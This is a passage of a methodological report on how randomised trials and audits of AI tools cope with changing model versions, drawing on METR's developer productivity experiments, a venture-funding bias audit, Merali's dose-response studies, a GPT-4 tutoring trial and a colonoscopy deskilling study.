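Keeping participants on one model version makes a trial less realistic, and not only because the model gets old. Participants can see newer chatbots on their phones, and some will prefer them. If people assigned to version 1 do half their work with version 2 on a private account, the trial estimates the effect of being offered version 1, which could be quite different from the effect of using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what participants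 use and setting a rule in advance, such as requiring the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should still keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, with a separate estimate for those who followed the rule. Dropping the rule-breakers would undo the randomisation, because people who seek out newer models probably differ from people who don't.

Freezing the model is better when someone has to decide about one specific model, or when the researchers want to know why an effect occurs. For an employer choosing a subscription, the changing service is closer to what staff will use, so the researchers should let it change and record the dates of the changes. A larger trial could estimate both effects by randomly assigning people to a frozen version, the changing service or no AI. It would need about 50% more participants than a trial with two groups of the same size.

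### People and control groups change too

A frozen model can have a different effect in July than in January because people have had more practice with AI. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study expected little benefit among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. If researchers repeated a trial six months later with the same snapshot and new recruits, the recruits would probably be more skilled users, so the trial would estimate the model's effect for a different population.

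This is a particular problem for safety decisions. Another interviewee distinguished how well people can use an AI system now from how well they could use it after several more years of practice. A trial at launch can measure the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model may need to know the second, because people will get better at using the model as they practice.

The control condition can also change, and in VanderWeele and Hernán's framework it can have versions just as the treatment can. If control participants were allowed to use their usual tools and their search engine started to offer AI answers, the frozen chatbot's advantage would shrink even though the chatbot hadn't changed. An interviewee made a similar point about coding assistants, which replaced tools that already completed lines of code. The benefit of a coding assistant depends on whether researchers compare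 it with those tools or with a plain text editor.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish this control group from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies. Moving the baseline can hide a large change. If each of five successive models raises scores by 3 points over the one before, five trials that each use the previous model as the comparison will all show a small effect, while the total gain over working without AI reaches 15 points. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem.

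A group that uses no AI would solve the baseline problem if people agreed to join it. Two experiments by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, show how quickly recruiting such a group can become difficult.

### METR's two experiments with software developers

METR ran its first experiment from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up.

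*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR experiment, which started in August 2025 and used newer tools. Ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones together supplied more than 800 tasks. The next table gives the results as a change in task time, so a negative number means tasks were faster with AI.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
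|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated effect of AI on these developers went from a slowdown to a speedup within a year, but both of the later intervals include zero, so the second experiment alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may not be typical of that group. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, which may partly explain why their result differs.

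In its second experiment, METR let developers use current tools instead of freezing the model, so it was estimating something close to a service effect. Freezing the model would not have solved the experiment's main problem, which came from what developers had become used to outside the study.

A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them $50 an hour to do tasks they chose themselves, and some declined to take part. One of the original developers said they were torn between helping to provide new data and enjoying AI. METR concludes that the experiment was missing the people with the highest expectations of AI.

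Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join also said in surveys that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, an average saving of 22%. If the developer withholds those two, the experiment finds a saving of 5%.

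METR also cut pay from $150 an hour in the first experiment to $50 in the second. Based on interviews and surveys, METR (2026) attributes the missing people and tasks mainly to rising expectations of AI, and says lower pay probably contributed. The tools and the pay both changed between the two experiments, so the task times can't show how much each mattered.

Even the recorded times had become hard to interpret, because many developers now used AI agents, which can work for long periods without help. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a task, and the developer spends ten minutes of that hour instructing it and checking the result, and the rest on unrelated work. The developer could record the task as taking either an hour or ten minutes. METR considered this a less severe problem than the missing tasks.

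It reported other, similar problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had been randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that AI changed the quality of their code or how much documentation they wrote, so a task finished faster did not always produce the same work. Some also attempted different kinds of tasks because they had access to agents.

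METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. The view that the true speed-up is larger depends on developers being right about which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first experiment they were wrong about AI's overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, provides a little evidence that their predictions about individual tasks were informative. It estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and a 12% speed-up on those that developers had predicted, before tasks were randomly assigned, would be substantially quicker with AI. But the reanalysis covers only tasks that developers submitted, so it can't show how large the effect would have been on the ones they kept back.

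### METR's alternatives and its later results

METR listed six other ways to study developers' productivity, shown in the next table. METR itself points out the weaknesses of questionnaires and of assigning each developer to a single group. The other weaknesses follow from the designs.

| Alternative | What METR would do differently | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments | Run shorter studies, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules | They reveal little about months of use |
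| Observational data | Study records of real work, such as code and transcripts of AI sessions | No lottery decides who uses AI |
| Questionnaires | Choose questions more carefully and combine them with studies of how people spend time | People may misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Fixed tasks | Set the task, so that developers can't hold back the ones they want to do with AI | The task may not resemble their own work |
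| Evaluations of AI agents | Test what agents can complete on their own | They don't measure how much people gain |
| Assignment by developer | Have each developer use AI for every task or for none | More developers may refuse to join, and the estimates become less precise |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes the original trial method as "now unreliable" and mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as one replacement. METR has since published results from several other approaches, but none of them measures what the original experiments did.

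One approach, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compares agents' costs with human costs on the same task. The task was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it calls very uncertain. Working alone, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 made no real progress. METR didn't have to persuade anyone to work without AI, but it had to reconstruct the human costs afterwards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, that agents' abilities are becoming difficult to measure in other ways too.

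METR also studied a whole company, examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. The study had no control group, and METR acknowledged that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

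In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A trial of developers measures individual speed, so it couldn't have settled how much faster the company was progressing, even if everyone had followed the rules. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning because, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

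The closest successor to the developer trials is a pilot from November 30, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR asked all participants to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

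The design avoids several of the earlier difficulties. Nobody has to work without AI, participants can't withhold tasks, and counting only active human time resolves some of the confusion over agents working in parallel. But the pilot estimates only the difference between two model versions used by similar people, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full posts.

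## When a finding carries over to a later model

METR's pilot shows how much faster people completed one task with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. Someone reading the result a year later will probably be choosing between two other models. Carry-over is the extent to which a finding about one model holds for a later one. An effect can keep its direction but change in size, and two findings from the same study can carry over to different extents.

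### What carry-over requires

Researchers faced a simpler form of this problem long before chatbots, whenever they wanted to apply a trial's result to a different group of people. Suppose a chatbot raises writing scores by 12 points among people who are new to AI and by 4 points among experienced users. Half the participants in the trial are new to AI, so the average effect is 8 points. Two years later, only a fifth of office workers are new to AI. If the effect within each group is still the same, the average effect on the later workforce is:

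0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call this the problem of transportability. In their approach, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark everywhere the old and new settings might differ. They can then work out whether the old experiment, combined with measurements from the new setting, is enough to calculate the new effect. In the example, experience is the only difference, so reweighting the two groups is enough. The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term temporal validity when the new setting is a later time. That case is harder because nobody can measure a workforce or a model that doesn't exist yet.

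A similar calculation can work for a new model if the model affects people through the same causal path, researchers know which features change the size of the effect, and the model's features fall within the range they have already observed.

Suppose office workers lose writing skill because a chatbot drafts whole reports and they stop practising. A later version that drafts slightly better reports will probably have a similar effect, since the workers still aren't practising. A version that makes the user write the first draft and then comments on it could have the opposite effect, even if the provider presents both as routine upgrades.

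Statisticians use the term "effect modifier" for anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the user's experience. How often a chatbot is wrong and whether it asks follow-up questions might also be effect modifiers. A trial of a single version can't show which of the model's features matter, because everyone in the AI group used the same version.

The range matters because people may respond differently to a model unlike any they have used. Suppose researchers have tested versions that get between 5% and 20% of answers wrong, and found that people do better work with the more accurate ones. The next version gets 1% wrong. Its users might do better still, or they might stop checking and miss the few mistakes that remain. The earlier trials can't show which will happen, because nobody in them used a model that was so rarely wrong.

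### Four kinds of claim

Researchers can seldom verify all three conditions, so it helps to know which findings are least likely to carry over to a later model. Iacono sorts claims about AI into four kinds and rates how sensitive each is to a new release.

| Kind of claim | Examples | Sensitivity to a new release | What Iacono asks researchers to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, pass rates, "AI can't do this" | High | Date the claim, list newer releases and retest if the conclusion might change |
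| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, speed, cost | High when the product or its settings change | Report the full set-up and name the changes that would call for a new test |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of failure, effects of how a question is worded | Varies, since a pattern may outlast a score | Retest typical failures and say which mechanism should persist |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption | Often lower | Ask whether the mechanism depends on the model's abilities or design |

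Iacono derived the ratings from his audit of 40 papers and describes them as an unvalidated proposal. The high rating for claims about ability is easy to defend. He cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.6 scored 5.8 to 15.1 points higher on four benchmarks than GPT-5.5, a model from the same family. He cautions that such comparisons can also reflect changes in prompts and tools.

The lower rating for effects on people is less certain. Whether students learn from a chatbot may depend on whether it gives them the answer, which a provider can change overnight. Several recent experiments used enough models to test parts of the classification.

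### Direction and size across successive models

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) followed an error pattern across models for 13 months. Each model acted as a venture fund. It received a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch fixed and varied the founder's name and university, so a consistent difference in funding had to come from the name or the university. Half the profiles listed Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half listed a lower-ranked university in the same country.

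Facchini ran four models in September 2025. A year later, only one of them was still available under the same name and through the same route, so the second round covered that model and five newer ones. A third round, in October 2026, used six models and six pitches. A full run of one model on one pitch took 5,400 requests, and the three rounds took 248,400 in total.

The next table gives the advantage for founders from elite universities on the original pitch. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

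| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.24 | V4-Pro: 0.77 | V4-Pro: 0.84 |
| Mistral | Large 2411: 0.23 | Large 2512: 0.51 | Large 2512: 0.57 |
| Anthropic | None tested | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.88 |

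Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run. Across the six pitches in October, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that the models share this preference because they learned from similar data, in which investors rewarded an elite education. If so, the preference comes from the training data and persists when the model changes, but the audit didn't test that explanation.

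The form of the bias was less stable. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and among the founders it funded, it gave the elite ones about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. Anyone relying on the 2025 audit would have focused on the amounts and missed most of the new model's bias, which was in its choice of whom to fund.

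Whether an effect has changed in size can also depend on the scale. Mistral's gap more than doubled when measured in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, but fell slightly in euros, from about €24,000 to €20,000. The first measure rose because the new model's amounts varied less. Facchini found no clear difference between the two gaps in euros.

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time, because Facchini tested three of the four original models a year before their successors. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the exception because both ran on the same day in September 2026. The elite advantage was about €13,000 with GPT-4.1 and €25,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two models did differ clearly when Facchini tested the effects of university, gender and origin together.

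Results also changed for models whose names stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1's figure rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by half, which Facchini attributes to that model's general instability. Some of the apparent difference between an old model and its successor may therefore be ordinary variation. Facchini developed the theory that the bias keeps its direction but changes in size after he had seen the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can't independently confirm it. However, the prediction that the bias would favour elite founders on the new pitches came before the October data.

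Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found absolute scores much less predictable in *The Moving Target*. They tested three successive generations of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using the same 200 questions per benchmark for every model. Across the 40 changes from one generation to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 percentage points. They calculated that chance alone would have produced about 2.22 points if nothing had changed between generations, but they call this a rough reference, not a significance test.

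Nineteen of the 40 changes were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Mistral's stayed between 50.0% and 51.2%. Someone who assumed that each new model would score at least as well as the last would have been nearly right about Mistral but wrong by as much as 27 points about Qwen.

That audit covered only small models, with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four of the five benchmarks were modified versions, and Fan and colleagues decline to extend their result to larger models or to those available only through a provider. Their evidence suggests that scores need to be measured again after a release, but 8 points is not a useful estimate of how much GPT-5.6 Sol differs from GPT-5.5.

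The two audits may disagree about direction partly because they measured different things. Facchini compared how the same model judged two groups of founders, so the preference would remain if a new version gave everyone 10% less money. Fan and colleagues measured each model's own score, which could move with any change in how the model answered. A trial with human participants also compares groups, but only the AI group uses the model, so a better or worse version changes that group's results and therefore the difference between the groups.

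### Why more participants don't help

A researcher who tests one model on 10,000 people learns a lot about that model but can't tell how much effects vary between models. To generalise to new versions, researchers have to treat the versions themselves as a sample.

Suppose four very large trials each test a different version of a chatbot, and the versions raise scores by 10, 14, 9 and 15 points. The mean is 12. The standard deviation, s, measures how far the four effects are from that mean:

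s = √[(4 + 4 + 9 + 9) / 3] ≈ 2.94

A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average effect of versions like these, while a 95% prediction interval shows where the effect of one new version is likely to fall. The calculation uses a multiplier of 3.18 instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, because four values give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Confidence interval: 12 ± 3.18 × 2.94 × √(1/4) ≈ 7.3 to 16.7

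Prediction interval: 12 ± 3.18 × 2.94 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 1.5 to 22.5

The researchers can be fairly sure that chatbots of this kind help on average, but they can say only that the fifth version will probably help, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the average. Adding people to the four trials would change neither interval, because the example already treats each trial's result as exact. Testing more versions would narrow both, as the next table shows for the same mean and standard deviation.

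| Versions tested | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 to 16.7 | 1.5 to 22.5 |
| 8 | 9.5 to 14.5 | 4.6 to 19.4 |
| 16 | 10.4 to 13.6 | 5.5 to 18.5 |

The prediction interval shrinks slowly and never reaches zero width, because versions really do differ. Most trials that test a single model include only one version, so researchers can't calculate the standard deviation from them.

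In real trials, some of the spread would come from sampling error. If each of the four results had a standard error of 2 points, sampling error would account for nearly half of the variance between them, and the versions would differ less than they appear to. Larger trials would reduce only the part of the spread that comes from sampling error.

The calculation also assumes that the versions are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known about the fifth version distinguishes it from the other four. A trend over time would break this assumption. If the four effects had come in the order 9, 10, 14 and 15, the mean and both intervals would be the same, but a straight line fitted to the results would predict 17.5 for the fifth. Exchangeability is also doubtful if the first four versions come from one company and the fifth from another. Versions built on the same underlying model may behave so similarly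 that four of them provide little more information than one.

Facchini's audit has a similar problem with names. Each run used 36 founder names, with 150 requests for each. The repeated requests improve the estimate for each name but don't increase the number of names tested. The elite advantage in GPT-4.1 fell from 0.47 to 0.37 within a year, even though Facchini requested the same dated snapshot. The fall is statistically significant if each request counts as a separate observation, but not in the stricter test of whether it would also appear with other names.

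### Treating capability as a dose

Researchers can narrow a wide prediction interval if they know why versions differ. In drug trials, researchers often give groups different doses and plot the response, which lets doctors estimate the effect of a dose between two tested ones. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that treat a model's capability much like a dose.

In the first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. He randomly assigned them to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI, and experienced translators graded the results. He measured the dose by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. In a second experiment, reported under the same main title, Merali (2025) tested 13 models with more than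 500 consultants, data analysts and managers.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | About 10 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Change in task time for ten times the compute | −12.3% (p = 0.001) | About −6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Change in quality of assisted work for ten times the compute | +0.25 points on a 7-point scale (p < 0.001) | No clear change (p ≈ 0.85) |

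The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if compute had no effect, so only the translators' results are clearly more than chance. The quality result for the other professions covers only analytical tasks.

For the second group, Merali found a clearer relationship with a model's release date, with each later year of release associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). He attributes a little over half of that to compute and the rest to better methods, but the split depends on the imprecise compute estimate. Merali also gave the control group, which had no AI, a date of November 2022, as if its members had used a model from that month. If the 8% calculation included the control group, some of the apparent progress between models could be the difference between having AI and not having it.

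The quality results from the second experiment are directly relevant to whether a finding carries over to a later model. Merali also had experts grade the models' unaided answers. Those grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. Participants working with the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, improving the weaker models' answers and making the stronger models' answers worse.

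A researcher who tested only an early model and reported an average grade of about 4.3 would have predicted the grades with later models well. That fits Iacono's view that findings about people last longer. But task time changed within the same experiment, and among the translators quality changed too. It isn't clear why the professions differ. Consultants may find it harder than translators to recognise an answer better than their own. They had a reason not to edit good answers, because Merali doubled their pay for grades of 5 or more, which the strongest models' unedited answers would have reached on average.

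Skill was an effect modifier among the translators. A tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 21.1% for those who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI, but by only 4.9% for the faster half. An agency with mostly fast translators should therefore expect a smaller gain from a better model than the average, and could adjust the estimate as in the earlier example of new and experienced users.

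A more ambitious use of a dose-response curve is to extend it to models that don't exist yet. To predict US productivity growth over the next decade, Merali's first paper estimates the effect of models trained with 100,000 times as much compute as those he tested. For the same purpose, the second paper assumes that task times keep falling by 8% a year. These estimates are useful as scenarios, but they don't meet the condition that a new version must lie within the observed range. The quality results show how quickly an extrapolation can go wrong, because even within the range Merali tested, assisted work did not improve in step with the models' own answers.

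The causal path may change too. Participants in the second experiment used a text chat and had little access to other software. On tasks that needed outside tools, such as building slides or Gantt charts, newer models saved about 5% a year, which Merali could not distinguish from zero. An agent that makes the slides itself is a different kind of help from a text chat, so this result is weak evidence about agents. Merali notes that the set-up may understate what current models can do on such tasks.

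The number of versions tested still limits a dose-response curve. Each experiment had hundreds of participants but only 13 models, and the models differed in more than compute and release date. A fourteenth model could fall well off the curve because of its tone, its speed or how readily it refuses.

### The Oxford study of health advice

Critics and defenders can both find support in the Oxford University study that Axios used as an example of research delay. Members of the public used one of three models, including GPT-4o, to work out what was wrong in a medical case and what to do about it. According to Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher, participants using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. The researchers concluded that current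 language models aren't ready for direct patient care.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the study covered only those three models, as Axios reports. His objection applies more strongly to some parts of the study than to others.

The objection that newer models have since been released is strong against the percentages, which measure how well people did with three particular models. Fan and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a score to stay the same from one generation to the next. The objection is also strong against the word "current" in the conclusion, because by the time readers saw it, the word covered models that no participant had used.

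In a new trial, a better model might help the AI group, but the control group might also improve if its members' search engines offer AI answers. The trial could then again find no difference between the groups, even though both had become much better at the task.

Roose's objection is weakest against the researchers' explanation. They read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. People who don't know which symptoms matter will probably leave some out whichever model they use. But the researchers also found that the models gave misleading information, and a newer model may do that less. It may also ask about the missing symptoms, as a doctor would, which would remove much of the problem.

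Merali's results can support either side. The translators' work improved with better models, but the consultants' work did not, which suggests that people can be the bottleneck. Neither group was describing anyone's symptoms.

A new trial could resolve much of this by randomly assigning people to use GPT-4o or a recent model on the same medical cases. The researchers would also give each model the full case notes, to see how it does when no user leaves anything out. If the recent model does better with the notes but people using it do no better, the Oxford explanation has carried over. If people using it also do much better, Roose was right about the explanation as well as the percentages.

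Axios groups the Oxford study with one led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. That team prompted older models, including GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Its finding is about what the models wrote, so it is less likely to hold for a later model than a finding about what patients forget to mention.

### What researchers need to report

Readers can't judge whether a finding carries over to a later model if they don't know what the researchers tested. Several reporting standards for different kinds of study address this. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the usual checklist for clinical trials, adds 14 items. They cover the version of the algorithm, the policy on updates and how people worked with the system, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The paper also notes that CONSORT-AI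 assumes the treatment stays the same during a trial.

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that no existing standard covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an off-the-shelf model on a practical task without running a randomised trial. They propose a 13-item checklist for these studies, VERSIO-AI, which authors can also add to a standard such as CONSORT-AI. It covers the model and the settings that affect its performance, such as whether it could reason at length or use tools. To show why such details matter, they calculate that if nine settings each reduce performance to 90% of what is possible, and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so the 39% figure isn't an estimate for any actual study.

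Iacono's version of the list, Model Facts, includes the exact model, the provider, the region, how the researchers accessed the model, the dates of testing, the standing instructions and the tools available. He also wants authors to state, when the paper is accepted, which newer models have appeared and which conclusions they might affect. That takes an author perhaps an hour and doesn't require a new experiment.

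These lists help readers identify the treatment, but readers of a study of people also need evidence about when its findings carry over. If a trial spans several versions and each has its own control participants, it should report a result for each version as well as the average. Authors should report effects separately for novices and experienced users, so that readers can reweight them. They should also explain how they think the effect comes about and what would prevent it from happening that way. For the Oxford study, one such change might be a model that reliably asks about missing symptoms.

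Iacono recommends a sentinel bridge when a conclusion is both important and likely to change. The researchers choose a small set of revealing cases in advance and rerun them on a newer model. Of the 40 papers in his audit, 35 included a model whose family already had a successor, but only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on one. He notes that nobody has yet checked whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

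A rerun of a study of people probably has to include people. If Merali had retested only the models' own answers, he would have seen grades rise steeply and could have concluded that his participants' work was improving too. A rerun with 50 new participants costs more than retesting a model on a set of prompts, and it would detect only a large change. It would still be much cheaper than repeating a six-month trial, although it couldn't test an effect that takes six months to appear.

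Even careful authors can't find out some details about the model they used. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT to help write his paper and filled in his own Model Facts for it. He could give the name shown on the screen, but not the exact version or default settings, because ChatGPT doesn't display them.

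## Outcome measures that keep their meaning across versions

An exact version name identifies the model a study tested, but to compare that study with one on a later version, readers also need an outcome that means the same thing in both. Researchers define a version-agnostic outcome without reference to any model, so they can measure it the same way after the model changes. One example is a student's mark in a supervised exam taken without a computer, because the questions and marking scheme stay the same whether the student revised with GPT-4, GPT-5.6 Sol or a textbook.

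A model score measures a model's own answers, such as the share of exam questions that GPT-5 gets right. It can rise while people do no better, as it did in Merali's second experiment. Some measures that researchers collect from people also depend on the model. The share of a chatbot's suggestions that a participant accepts has no equivalent in a control group without AI, and usage records such as messages per day can fall because a task takes fewer messages with a new version. Researchers can quickly check a measure by asking whether they could collect it from someone who has never used AI.

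### Four kinds of outcome

| Outcome | Example | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after AI is withdrawn | A closed-book exam | The skill people have on their own | It matters less for people who will always have AI |
| Quality of finished work, judged blind | Experts grade reports without knowing who used AI | What people and AI produce together | Graders may reward polish, and their standards can change |
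| Validated scales of wellbeing or dependence | A questionnaire on loneliness | How people feel or see their own habits | People may come to read the questions differently |
| Results for an organisation or its clients | Complaints from customers, or cancers in patients | Whether the work had the intended benefit | They take a long time and have many other causes |

The right outcome measure depends on the decision it will inform. A medical school needs to know what its graduates can do if the AI system fails, while an employer who will always provide AI may care more about the finished work.

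Blind grading keeps the graders' opinions of AI out of the scores, but participants still know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how they work. Paskov and colleagues therefore call blind grading a partial remedy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing, and that an outcome may measure only the part of a task that the model makes easier. Graders of a legal memo could reduce both problems by checking its citations and arguments against a list before they judge the prose.

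Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking that its answers agree with other evidence of the same thing. A loneliness scale doesn't need to mention AI, but a scale of dependence on AI does, so its questions should fit any AI product. "I feel uneasy when I can't ask an AI for help" still makes sense after a change of model, while a question about missing GPT-4o does not.

### An exam after practice with GPT-4

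*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured what students could do after losing access to AI. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems similar to those they had practised.

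The classes differed only in the practice period. Control classes used their books and notes. Classes with "GPT Base" used a simple chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. Classes with "GPT Tutor" used the same model with longer hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. These instructions also included the correct solutions. The next table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Control average | Difference with GPT Base | Difference with GPT Tutor |
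|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI in two of the groups | 0.284 | +0.137 (48% higher) | +0.361 (127% higher) |
| Exam, without AI | 0.321 | −0.054 (17% lower) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

Practice scores alone would have suggested that both tutors helped, but neither improved exam results, and students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than students who had never had AI. A questionnaire about learning would have missed this, because students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

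The practice score also depended heavily on the model. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that GPT Base was right 51% of the time when they asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. They estimate that it raised practice scores by 0.362 on problems it always got right, compared with 0.137 on average. A more accurate successor would therefore have produced much better practice scores even if students had studied in the same way. The exam score keeps its meaning across versions because students take the exam without a model's help.

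The exam loss may or may not carry over to a more accurate model. Bastani and colleagues think it arose mainly because students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and asked it for solutions, rather than because its mistakes misled them. If so, better answers wouldn't remove the harm. But on problems GPT Base always got right, they estimate an exam loss of 0.035 with a standard error of 0.027, which is also compatible with no loss. The exam came straight after practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered months later.

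A later meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no statistically significant difference in learning between model versions, although ChatGPT-4 outperforms ChatGPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The paper suggests this is because teaching tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do. The result fits the view that findings about learning stay valid longer than model scores, but the analysis may have missed a real difference.

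### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The students in Turkey were learning something new, but a study of colonoscopy (examining the bowel with a camera) tested whether experienced doctors lose a skill they already have. Its outcome measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced ENDO-AID, an image-recognition system from Olympus that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It left out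 the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The last row shows that the apparent effect of AI depends on the comparison. AI appears to raise detection by about 3 points compared with unassisted examinations from the same months, but detection with AI was about 3 points lower than in the months before AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors who carried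 out the control examinations were also using AI in other examinations.

Every centre in the study introduced AI, so there was no comparison group and other changes could explain the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said the heavier workload might have affected the findings. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average.

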